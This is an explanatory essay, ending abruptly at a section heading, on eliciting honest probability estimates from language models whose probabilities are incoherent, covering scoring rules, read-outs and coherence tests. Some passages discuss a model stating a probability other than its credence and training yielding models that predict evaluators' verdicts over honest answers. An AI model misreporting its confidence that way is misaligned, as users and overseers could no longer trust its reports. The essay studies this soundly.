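# Eliciting honest probability estimates from language models whose probabilities are incoherent

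## What it takes to ask a model for its honest probability

People increasingly use language models as forecasters, asking for the probability that a flood will happen or that a study supports a medical claim. Programs also use these probabilities, comparing them with a threshold to decide whether to flag a claim or pass a case to a human. Probability elicitation is the practice of getting a forecaster to state the probabilities it believes. Its main tool is the scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability against the outcome. Under a well-chosen rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. But the proof of this assumes that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and those of language models often don't.

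Suppose a user asks a model for the probability that a bill will pass the legislature by June, and the model answers 70%. In a new session, with no record of the first, the user asks for the probability that the bill will not pass by June, and the model answers 50%. Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. It isn't clear which answer, if either, is the model's honest estimate.

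Several explanations fit a model that gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and a 50% chance that it will not. Its estimate for passage may be 70%, and it may have mishandled the word "not". Its estimate may instead be 50%, with the 70% being the error. Or its estimate may be about 60%, and a tendency to agree with whatever statement a question contains may have added ten points to both replies. The model may also be adjusting an answer to suit the user, or there may be no single estimate behind the replies.

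### Credence, coherence and the Dutch book

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a bill will pass has a credence of 0.8 that it will. A model's report is honest if the probability it states matches its credence, assuming it has one. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, judged it plausible that language models have credences but found the evidence inconclusive.

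A set of probabilities is coherent when a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry explains what this requires for a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. No possibility gets a negative number, the numbers sum to 1, and a statement's probability is the total for the possibilities in which it is true. Most of the rules that people apply to models follow from this. A statement and its negation must sum to 1, so a model that gives a bill a 0.7 chance of passing must give it a 0.3 chance of failing. An event can't be more likely than something it implies. A bill that passes by June has also passed by December, so a model can't give 0.7 for June and 0.6 for December. Conjunctions must obey the product rule. If a model gives the bill a 0.8 chance in the lower house and a 0.5 chance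 in the upper house once it gets there, it must give the bill a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of clearing both.

None of these rules mentions what happens to the bill. Anyone can check them today, without waiting for June.

The traditional argument for obeying the rules of probability is based on betting. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in a statement, it should be willing to pay 70 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the statement is true. A model that gives a bill a 0.7 chance of passing and a 0.5 chance of failing should then pay 70 dollars for a ticket on passage and 50 dollars for a ticket on failure. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model spends 120 dollars to get back 100 and loses 20 dollars whether or not the bill passes. A set of bets that loses money for the forecaster in every outcome is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities summed to less than 1, the other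 party could guarantee a profit by buying both tickets from the model instead. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure a model's incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against its forecasts.

The argument has known weak points. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who hates gambling may be very confident of something and still refuse a cheap bet on it, so betting behaviour doesn't always reflect credences. Avoiding a sure loss is also a practical reason to be coherent, and it gives a forecaster who never bets little reason to think that coherent estimates are closer to the truth. But the practical reason is enough for software that acts on a model's probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026) explain in *Beyond Calibration* that incoherence makes the system's actions depend on whether a question was phrased positively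 or negatively.

### Four virtues that come apart

People want an estimate to be coherent, accurate, calibrated and honest. Accuracy is closeness to what happens. The Brier score measures it as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better; a forecast of 0.7 for a bill that passes scores 0.09. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the claims to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should come true. Honesty is agreement between the stated probability and the forecaster's own judgement. In weather forecasting, Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished this from a forecast's agreement with the weather and from its value to the people who use it.

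Evaluations of language models report calibration more than any other virtue, and it is surprisingly easy to achieve. If 30% of bills pass, a forecaster that says 30% for every bill is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the bills that will pass from those that will fail. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show formally that a predictor that always outputs the overall success rate has a calibration error of exactly zero. They add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the forecaster. If the set included only bills that failed, the same 30% forecast would be badly calibrated.

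A calibrated forecaster can still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred bills like the one in the example a 70% chance of passing, and seventy pass. The model is well calibrated on that question. But if asked whether each bill would fail, it would have said 50% every time, when only thirty failed. The incoherence shows only when someone asks both questions, which is why Li and colleagues argue that good calibration on one form of a question doesn't establish agreement across forms.

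Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. If a model gives a bill a 0.99 chance of passing and a 0.01 chance of failing, the two numbers are coherent, but if the bill fails, the Brier score on each is about 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives a milder example, in which someone assigns 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails for a fair coin. An incoherent forecast can also be more accurate than a coherent one. If a model gives 0.9 to passing and 0.2 to failing, and the bill passes, it scores 0.01 and 0.04, while a coherent forecast of 0.5 for each outcome scores 0.25 on both. But probabilities that exactly matched the true frequencies would be coherent, so incoherence always means that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

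A model can give accurate, calibrated and coherent probabilities without being honest. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) raises the possibility that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by copying the way a calibrated person talks. A model could also hold a probability of 0.9 for a claim but say 0.7, then say 0.3 when asked about the claim's negation. Those two answers sum to 1, so they would pass the complement check. Conversely, a model that held 0.7 for the claim and 0.5 for its negation, and reported both, would be honest but incoherent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores honesty and accuracy separately, and reports that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

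Outcomes can grade accuracy and calibration, and logic can grade coherence. Honesty is harder, because grading it takes some independent handle on the credence.

### Three ways to read a probability out of a model

Experimenters have to choose a way of getting a probability from the model, called a read-out, because no single entry in its weights records its credence about the bill. Three read-outs are in common use.

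The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one, and the model writes a number such as "70%". Lin and colleagues had to train GPT-3, a model from 2020, to state probabilities for its answers to arithmetic problems. With later chat models, asking is usually enough.

Another read-out looks at the model's output one step earlier. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probabilities of the two options. The usual estimate rescales them so that they sum to 1:

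$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.42 to the token "True" and 0.18 to "False", the estimate is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70. This method requires access to token probabilities, which some companies don't offer for their models.

The third read-out is a frequency. The experimenter asks the same question many times in fresh sessions, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates each group's share of the total. Keeling and Street use the example of who directed *Fight Club*. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, its inferred credence in that answer is about 95%. If it names him in 40 and various other directors in the rest, the inferred credence is about 40%. For the bill, 70 replies of "yes" out of 100 would give 0.70.

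The three need not agree, and the share of samples is the clearest case. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 trying to give the right yes-or-no answer should answer "yes" every time, so the share would be 100%. The share equals the credence only if the model answers in proportion to its confidence. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness and note that work on repeated sampling usually relies on it tacitly.

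The share also moves with a setting that has nothing to do with the bill. Temperature, written T, controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Each token k has a raw score x, and the model turns scores into probabilities by

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1. The same scores give "yes" a probability of 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest 1 as the least arbitrary choice because training normally uses it, but they add that nobody has explained why the frequencies should then track a credence. The least arbitrary temperature also need not give the best calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models further trained on human feedback were poorly calibrated until the temperature was raised to 2.5.

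Token probabilities have a different problem because they attach to strings of text, while credences attach to claims. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that the bill will pass. One can add up the probabilities of these synonyms, but Keeling and Street ask how to merge a 70% chance of the token "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably", and there is no obvious answer. The rescaling formula above discards "probably".

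The text before an answer can greatly change how confident a model appears to be in it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four sets of questions and computed the probability of each answer's own tokens, a measure closely related to the "True" read-out. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a confidence level. Because the answers were identical, the nearly five-fold difference in apparent confidence came from the preceding text. The ranking of answers from least to most confident also changed.

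Studies disagree about which read-out is best, probably in part because the answer depends on the context. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that stated numbers were better calibrated than token-based ones in several closed models, with mixed results for an open one. Other studies have favoured token probabilities or repeated sampling. When Kim and Kang changed the context, the better-calibrated read-out changed in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set.

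Stated probabilities are also an imperfect measure. The model samples them like any other text, so the same prompt can return 70% once and 65% the next time. Averaging repeated answers removes this noise but not a consistent bias, which can differ between ways of reading probabilities from the same model. Li and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B about statements and their negations. Its stated probabilities for each pair summed to slightly more than 1 on average, while the probabilities taken from its first token ("yes" or "no") summed to about 0.26 less than 1. The model therefore leans slightly towards yes in its stated numbers and heavily towards no in its token probabilities.

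A strong model's stated probability looks like a reasonable starting point. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently framed requests about the same cases, some asking for probabilities and some for decisions, and inferred the single hidden number that best explained the replies. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of that number, especially in the most capable models. Weaker models' replies were much less consistent with one another.

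### The order of work

The total of 120% for the bill proves that something is wrong, but not what. According to Matta and colleagues, such a violation means that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the read-out doesn't report them faithfully, or both.

It makes sense to start with what a scoring rule or training process rewards the model for reporting, and how far the usual guarantee holds when the model's probabilities conflict. The next step is to test coherence, because one answer can't reveal a conflict and models differ a good deal. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found a roughly 4.5-fold spread across seven frontier models on one such test. If the conflict is large enough to matter, someone has to combine the answers into one estimate or retrain the model to make them more consistent. Checking for misreporting is worthwhile only after that, because a habit of agreeing and a deliberate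 distortion can both produce 70% and 50%, and the distortion is hard to detect while the ordinary inconsistency remains. The last step is to decide what to tell the person who asked. For this bill, that might be 60%, a range from 50% to 70%, or that the model has no settled estimate.

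## Why scoring rules reward honesty only from a coherent reporter

It helps to know which number a score would reward before asking whether a model's 70% is honest. Scoring rules for probabilities were developed because weather forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to suit the grading. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, describes how the meteorologist Glenn Brier addressed this problem in 1950. When forecasters had to predict a temperature as a single number, their best answer depended on how the graders measured error. It was the most probable temperature if the graders counted exact hits, the median if they averaged the absolute errors, and the mean if they used root-mean-square error. Brier instead asked for probabilities and graded them with a formula that forecasters couldn't exploit by adjusting their answers.

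### The proof for a single event

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of p that the bill will pass, and reports x. The rule charges a penalty of s(1, x) if the bill passes and s(0, x) if it fails. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected penalty is

$$p\,s(1,x) + (1-p)\,s(0,x)$$

The rule is strictly proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, this expression is smallest only at x = p. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) use this definition in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, but call such rules simply "proper".

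For the Brier score the penalties are (1 − x)² and x², so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$$

The first term depends only on the forecaster's credence, so the report doesn't affect it. The second term is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. With a credence of 0.7, a forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.22 if it reports 0.6 or 0.8, and 0.30 if it reports 1. Small exaggerations raise the expected penalty very little. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 that reports 0.65 raises its expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

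Absolute error looks like an equally sensible way to grade a forecast, but it fails the test. The expected penalty becomes

$$p(1-x) + (1-p)x = p + (1-2p)x$$

This is a straight line in x. If p is above one half, the line slopes downwards, so the best report is 1. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying that the bill is certain to pass.

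Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* gives an example in which absolute error rewards even an inconsistent answer over the honest one. Someone who believes that a die is fair has a credence of 5/6 in each of six claims of the form "this face will not come up". Under absolute error, this person expects a lower penalty from reporting certainty in all six claims, although one of them must be false. The inconsistent answer gets a total penalty of 1 however the die lands, compared with about 1.67 for the honest one.

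Joyce notes that among rules that raise the error to a fixed power, only the squared-error rule is strictly proper. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 minimizes its expected penalty by reporting about 0.60 if the exponent is 3, and about 0.84 if it is 1.5. Many rules outside this family are also strictly proper. The best known is the logarithmic rule, whose penalty is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't.

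The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about its expected score. Suppose a rule pays 100 dollars minus 100 times the Brier penalty. If a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 reports 0.7, it gets 91 dollars if the bill passes and 51 if it fails, or 79 on average. If it reports 0.5, it gets 75 dollars whatever happens, and a cautious forecaster may prefer the certain 75. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a payoff of this kind to show that the quadratic rule isn't proper for everyone. An experimenter who knows how the forecaster values money can correct for this by adjusting the payments so that the forecaster's satisfaction, rather than its income, follows the proper rule. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* extends such corrections to several other theories of how people treat risk.

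### When the credences don't add up

If a forecaster's credence that a bill will pass is p, its expected penalty weights the penalty if the bill passes by p and the penalty if it fails by 1 − p. For a coherent forecaster, 1 − p is also its credence that the bill will fail. But if a model has a credence of 0.7 that the bill will pass and 0.5 that it will fail, the weight on failure could be 0.3 or 0.5, and the definition of a strictly proper rule doesn't specify which. Joyce states that definition for "a coherent agent", and remarks that it is less clear what estimates credences support once they break the laws of probability.

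Norton takes the credences at face value. Suppose there are n possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and the forecaster has credences p₁ to pₙ that sum to S. It reports x₁ to xₙ, and the grader adds up the Brier penalties for all n reports. If the forecaster weights each outcome by its credence in that outcome, its expected penalty is

$$P = \sum_{k} p_k\Big[(1-x_k)^2 + \sum_{i \neq k} x_i^2\Big]$$

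Each report xᵢ contributes (1 − xᵢ)² with a weight of pᵢ, and xᵢ² with the weight of all the other outcomes, S − pᵢ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-2p_i(1-x_i) + 2(S-p_i)x_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_i = \frac{p_i}{S}$$

A forecaster whose credences sum to 1 does best by reporting them honestly. If they don't sum to 1, the score "rewards subjects for lying", as Norton puts it, because the forecaster does best by dividing each credence by the total so that the reports sum to 1. For the bill, that means reporting 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.583 for passing and 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.417 for failing. Weighting the two outcomes by its own credences, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.583 for these reports and 0.608 for reporting its actual credences.

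The result changes if the forecaster treats each question separately. For the first question, it puts a weight of 0.7 on passing and 0.3 on failing, so by the single-event proof it minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0.70. For the second, it puts 0.5 on each and reports 0.50. Both reports now match its credences. The penalties are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the weights the forecaster uses.

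Asking separately whether the bill will pass and whether it will fail doesn't guarantee that a forecaster with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 will report them honestly. *When Propriety Is Improper* (Blackwell and Drucker, 2017) defines the expected inaccuracy of a credence in a claim by weighting the case where the claim is false by the credence in its negation. A forecaster that calculated this way would weight the two outcomes by 0.7 and 0.5 even when asked only whether the bill will pass, and it would report 0.583. To report the honest 0.70, it would have to use 0.3 (one minus 0.7) as the chance of failure and ignore its separate credence of 0.5. A language model asked one question in a fresh session may well do that, if it calculates anything of the kind, because nothing in the session brings up the other question.

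There are other ways to form an expectation from incoherent credences, and Pruss (2021), in *valuations and credences*, doubts that any of them is privileged. Pruss's favourite, the level set integral, starts with the worse payoff and adds the extra payoff from the better outcome, multiplied by the credence in that outcome. A forecaster that used it for the bill would report 0.70 for passing and 0.30 for failing. Its credence of 0.5 in failure would not affect the report, because passing would have the better score and the calculation uses only the credence in the better outcome.

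### The dominance theorem

Predd and colleagues proved a result that, unlike these calculations, doesn't depend on a choice of weights. For any continuous, strictly proper rule whose penalties are summed over a finite list of events, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and no coherent forecast has such an alternative.

Suppose a model incoherently gives a bill a 0.95 chance of passing by June but only a 0.55 chance of passing by December. A forecast of 0.6 for June and 0.9 for December gets a lower total Brier penalty whatever happens: 0.17 against 0.205 if the bill passes by June, 0.37 against 1.105 if it passes between June and December, and 1.17 against 1.205 if it doesn't pass by December. The numbers are from Predd and colleagues, who use two abstract events.

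The proof is geometric. In the original example, a forecast is a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point on a plane. The correct answer is (1, 0) if the bill passes and (0, 1) if it fails. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these two points, which form the line segment between them. The model's forecast of (0.7, 0.5) lies off this segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.4).

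The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the correct answers. The shortest path from (0.7, 0.5) to the line meets it at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving along that path to the line reduces the squared distance to each end by the square of the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The penalty therefore falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the bill passes and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it fails.

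With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a solid region whose corners are the possible sets of correct answers. Let f be an incoherent forecast, g the nearest coherent one and v the correct answers. Then

$$\lVert v-g\rVert^2 \le \lVert v-f\rVert^2 - \lVert g-f\rVert^2$$

The last term is positive because f is outside the region, so g scores better whichever corner is correct. For other strictly proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a measure of separation defined by a convex function associated with the rule, and the same inequality holds. The nearest coherent forecast can then be slightly different. For example, under the logarithmic rule it gives the bill a 0.604 chance of passing.

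The other half of the theorem is that no other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. If one did, its average score, weighted by the coherent forecast's own probabilities, would also be at least as good. But under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a worse average score by those probabilities.

Bruno de Finetti, who also gave the betting argument for coherence, found the squared-error version of this result. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, explain that he came to prefer scores to bets because a forecaster naming betting prices might adjust them to what it expected its opponent to think. The same forecasts fail both tests, so if a model's probabilities are open to a Dutch book, other probabilities would have given it a better Brier score whatever happened. The general theorem depends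 on continuity. Schervish and colleagues show that under some discontinuous rules, an incoherent forecast may have no coherent alternative that beats it. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later showed that a weaker condition is enough, and that it also covers scores that aren't sums over events.

The running example now has three candidate reports for passage: 0.70, 0.583 and 0.60. Each belongs to a pair of reports.

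| Reports for passing and failing | Penalty if the bill passes | Penalty if it fails | Expected penalty with weights of 0.7 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As held: 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.740 | 0.608 |
| Renormalised: 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.347 | 0.681 | 0.583 |
| Projected: 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 | 0.584 |

Renormalising improves on the original credences' score if the bill fails but does slightly worse if it passes. Projection, another common repair, improves the score in both cases. So does any coherent forecast that puts the chance of passage between about 0.588 and 0.608.

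The theorem makes it very hard to design a rule that gets honest reports from an incoherent forecaster. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss builds on Norton's criticism to show why. Suppose that every incoherent forecast has an alternative that is certain to score better under the rule, and that a forecaster always prefers a report that is certain to score better. Then an incoherent forecaster will always prefer some other report to its own credences, however it calculates expectations.

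The forecaster that reported 0.70 and 0.50 is honest despite being incoherent, but only because it never compares the two answers. Taking each question alone, it expects a total penalty of 0.46 (0.21 plus 0.25) from its honest answers and 0.48 from reporting 0.60 and 0.40. The second pair is certain to receive a total penalty 0.02 lower, but the forecaster misses this because it doesn't recognize that both questions are about the same bill. Anyone who wants to know how a model would answer each question alone therefore has a reason to ask them in separate sessions, where the model has less opportunity to reconcile its answers.

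### Could the forecaster simply become coherent?

One reply is that this problem affects only irrational forecasters. A rational one would notice that its credences were incoherent, revise them to 0.6 and 0.4, and report the new values honestly. The ordinary proof would then apply again.

Norton disputes the first step because the argument for revising depends on the choice of score. Changing the Brier score's exponent from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 is enough to break his version of the argument. In the die example, the inconsistent answer beats the coherent one every time under absolute error. Norton concludes that strictly proper rules can't show that credences must be probabilities, because people designed those rules to favour probabilities. That is a serious objection to the theorem as an argument for coherence. It matters less to someone who has already decided to use the Brier score, because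 revising can still guarantee a better score under that rule.

Even if the forecaster does revise, nobody can recover its original credences from the new report alone. Credences of 0.7 and 0.5 lead to a projected forecast of 0.6 and 0.4, but so do credences of 0.8 and 0.6, or of 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the model's real estimate was 0.7 and it got the second answer wrong by mishandling the word "not". Revising to 0.6 would then mix that mistake into the first answer and remove the evidence of it.

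The theorem can support a standard for good credences without supporting a method for eliciting them. Joyce says explicitly that the scores in his argument grade credences rather than reports of them, and that believers don't choose their credences to get a good score. Whether this difference matters depends on why someone is asking. 0.60 may be better for a program that needs one number to act on, but an investigator who wants to know whether the model is misstating its view needs the original answers.

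### What a score rewards in training

The argument so far assumes that the forecaster wants a good score. Experimenters can usually assume that people prefer more money to less. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that it is hard to justify assuming that a language model has any particular preferences, and hard to offer it a credible reward.

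In four medical diagnosis tasks, the researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt saying that answers would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning, and for DeepSeek-R1, the reports differed by about as much as when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompt. Llama 4 Scout's reports changed substantially more. The small changes are what one would expect if the models were already reporting their credences, but also if they ignored the statement about scoring.

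Training gives a score a more direct effect. The training process adjusts the model so that outputs that scored well become more likely, whether or not the model wants anything. Take a large group of bills that look the same to the model, of which a fraction f pass. If the model reports x for all of them, its average Brier penalty is

$$f(1-x)^2 + (1-f)x^2 = f(1-f) + (x-f)^2$$

The algebra is the same as in the honesty proof, with the frequency f in place of the credence p, so the best report is now the frequency with which such bills pass. The model's credence doesn't appear in the formula. Definitions of a proper score in machine learning also leave it out. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) defines a rule as proper if the expected score is best when the prediction equals the true distribution of outcomes given the input.

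According to Norton, Brier's 1950 paper showed that a forecaster who gives the same forecast on every occasion scores best when that forecast matches the observed frequencies. The idea of using the same scoring formula to elicit private beliefs came from a separate literature that began around the same time.

The two readings can lead to different reports. Suppose a model is overconfident and has a credence of 0.9 that each bill in a group will pass, but only 70% do. Calculated from the model's own credence, the expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and 0.13 for reporting 0.7, so a forecaster with that credence who was trying to get a good score would report 0.9. But the actual average penalty would be 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.21 for reporting 0.7, so training pushes the report towards 0.7. Training could lower the credence to 0.7 as well, which would keep the report honest, or it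 could change only the report and leave the credence at 0.9. Both outcomes produce the same score, so a good score alone can't show that the report matches the credence.

Training also rewards agreement with the recorded outcomes, even when they are wrong. It is easy to check whether a bill passed, but people often have to judge whether a study supports a medical claim, and those who label the training data can make mistakes. If 60% of a certain kind of claim are true but the labellers mark 75% as true, reporting 0.75 scores best, and a model that had correctly estimated 0.6 would score worse for reporting it.

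*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes giving an agent incentives from training it. A scoring rule or an auction makes it worthwhile for an agent with fixed goals to be honest in one particular situation. This works only if the reward is real. For example, an auctioneer who wants bidders to reveal what a painting is worth to them has to give the painting to the winner. Training is supposed to shape the agent so that it stays honest later, when a user asks a question and no reward depends on the answer.

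There is still a case for rewarding accuracy. Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing a reward for true answers does best by saying what it believes is most likely to be true. They also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information gives true answers exactly when it gives honest ones. Their results concern plain assertions, for which they define the honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, but the reasoning carries over fairly naturally to probabilities. So when a model is very capable and its answers can be checked, good accuracy is some evidence of honesty.

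The problem arises on questions that the evaluators can't check. If their verdicts were always right in training, an agent that learned to predict those verdicts would do exactly as well there as an honest one. The two would answer differently on questions that the evaluators get wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the verdict-predictor even when all the feedback is correct, if the method doesn't favor one agent over another when both are equally capable on the training questions. They also prove that if the evaluators make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is capable enough ends up predicting the verdicts. The theorem about correct feedback doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also doesn't rule out training methods that use evidence from inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work.

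## Setting up a coherence test

To run a coherence test, the tester asks a model several logically related questions, compares the answers with an equation or inequality that they must satisfy, and measures how far they are from satisfying it. For the bill, the tester asks two questions and checks one sum. The tester must also choose the related questions, a read-out, how many decimal places to request, how often to repeat each question, and whether to ask both questions in one session. Finally, the test needs a measure of violation and a threshold above which a violation counts. Some of these choices can make an incoherent model look coherent.

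### The read-out

Matta and colleagues ran the same tests on stated probabilities, the probability of the token "True", and answer frequencies. Their main model, an open reasoning model called Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, answered each question 16 times at a temperature of 0.5. They sorted their tests into three groups.

Structural tests check coherence. One tests whether a model's confidence levels for all the different answers to a question sum to 1, as they should. The others use two-step questions, such as "In what year was this film's director born?" By the product rule, confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the director's identity multiplied by confidence in the birth year given that director. By entailment, a model should be at least as confident about the birth year after being told who the director is as it was before.

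Faithfulness tests check whether confidence stays the same when the question or the answer is reworded. Usefulness tests compare confidence with the truth by measuring calibration and discrimination (whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones). The questions came from three public collections: SimpleQA for short factual questions, MuSiQue for two-step questions and ParaRel for rewordings.

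The stated and token probabilities bunched near 1, whether or not the answers were right. This makes several tests very easy to pass. A model that reports 1.0 for the whole question, for the director and for the birth year satisfies the product rule, because 1 = 1 × 1. It also satisfies entailment, and if it reports 1.0 for every wording, it passes the paraphrase test too. On stated probabilities the average product-rule gap was only 0.060. Among the bunched read-outs, entailment failures were as low as 4.9% and the average shift between paraphrases was as low as 0.025. The bunching did show up in the sum over answers. If 16 sessions produce six different answers and the model is almost certain of each, the total is close to 6 instead of 1. The average gap was 5.1 for stated probabilities and 4.1 for token probabilities.

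Answer frequencies used the whole range from 0 to 1. Their calibration error, a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.251, compared with 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two read-outs. They also separated correct answers from wrong ones much better. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher frequency than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time, compared with less than 60% for the other read-outs. Frequencies satisfy the sum-to-1 test automatically because they are shares of a total, but they violated entailment on 31% of the two-step questions, missed the product rule by 0.257 on average, and shifted by 0.163 between paraphrases.

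The violations on 31% of questions could come from incoherent credences or from a failure of sampling faithfulness, the assumption that the model gives each answer in proportion to its confidence. Answer frequencies measure the model's credences only if that assumption holds.

Sampling temperature can make the assumption fail. Suppose a question has two steps, and that each step and the whole question have only one rival answer. At a temperature of 1, the model's frequencies are coherent, at 0.70 for each step and 0.49 for the whole question. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give 0.84 for each step and 0.48 for the whole question. The product of the steps is now 0.71, so the model fails the product rule because of the temperature setting.

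A factual error can also make a model fail the two-step tests, even if its probabilities are coherent. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the false claim that Anna directed a film, and nearly 100% to Anna's correct birth year. When asked when the film's director was born, it will give Anna's birth year with about 90% confidence. If the tester then tells it that Ben was the director, it may be only 30% confident about Ben's birth year. These numbers are coherent, but they fail the entailment test, which assumes that the model's first answer was based on the correct director. Some of the 31% may be factual errors of this kind.

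Chance also matters with only 16 answers per question. If a model gives its favourite answer 80% of the time, two batches of 16 will differ by about 0.11 on average, which is a large part of the 0.163 shift between paraphrases. But chance can't explain all the variation. In nine other models, the average spread between wordings ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, and in six models the spread grew when the number of samples rose from 4 to 16, though it should have shrunk if it were only noise. The size of the paraphrase sample is unclear, because the main text describes 1,500 facts and an appendix describes 35.

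Matta and colleagues conclude that improving calibration leaves the structural violations in place. In one comparison that supports this, a version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on human feedback had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 against 0.365) but a 15% larger product-rule gap. Another comparison fits less well, because a single change improved both calibration and coherence. Telling LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its product-rule gap from 0.244 to 0.144, though its sensitivity to paraphrasing stayed almost the same (0.498 before and 0.488 after).

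No read-out is reliable in every case. For token probabilities, Li and colleagues note that the most probable first token may not match the answer the model would go on to write, and that models favour some option labels regardless of the question. Stated probabilities are the usual choice for forecasts. It helps to look at how they are distributed before running any check on them, because a pass means little if nearly all of them are close to 1.

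### Sessions, decimal places and repeats

If a model gets both questions about the bill together, it can make the answers add up. Andrews and Sarkar asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events. They found clear incoherence when they asked each question in its own session, but when they put all 14 in one prompt, the incoherence fell to about the size of rounding error. Separate sessions are therefore the better test when different users will ask the questions.

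A prompt that hints at the consistency check can change the result. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of negation pairs whose probabilities summed to more than 0.2 above or below 1 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But with the same instruction, the share of large violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

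Rounding alone can create small violations. A model that rounds to the nearest five points can turn 72.5% and 27.5% into 75% and 30%, for a total of 105%. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which limits the effect of rounding on their measure to 0.00005. With whole percentages, the limit would be 0.005, more than the average violation they found in GPT-OSS-120B.

Repeating each question shows how much of a conflict is noise. Fluri and colleagues asked the models exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large paraphrase violations. In the stock-market study, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five attempts, so averaging them made little difference. Testers should compare averages or medians to isolate systematic conflicts. They should also score single answers if they want to know what users will experience,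 because most users ask only once.

### The related questions

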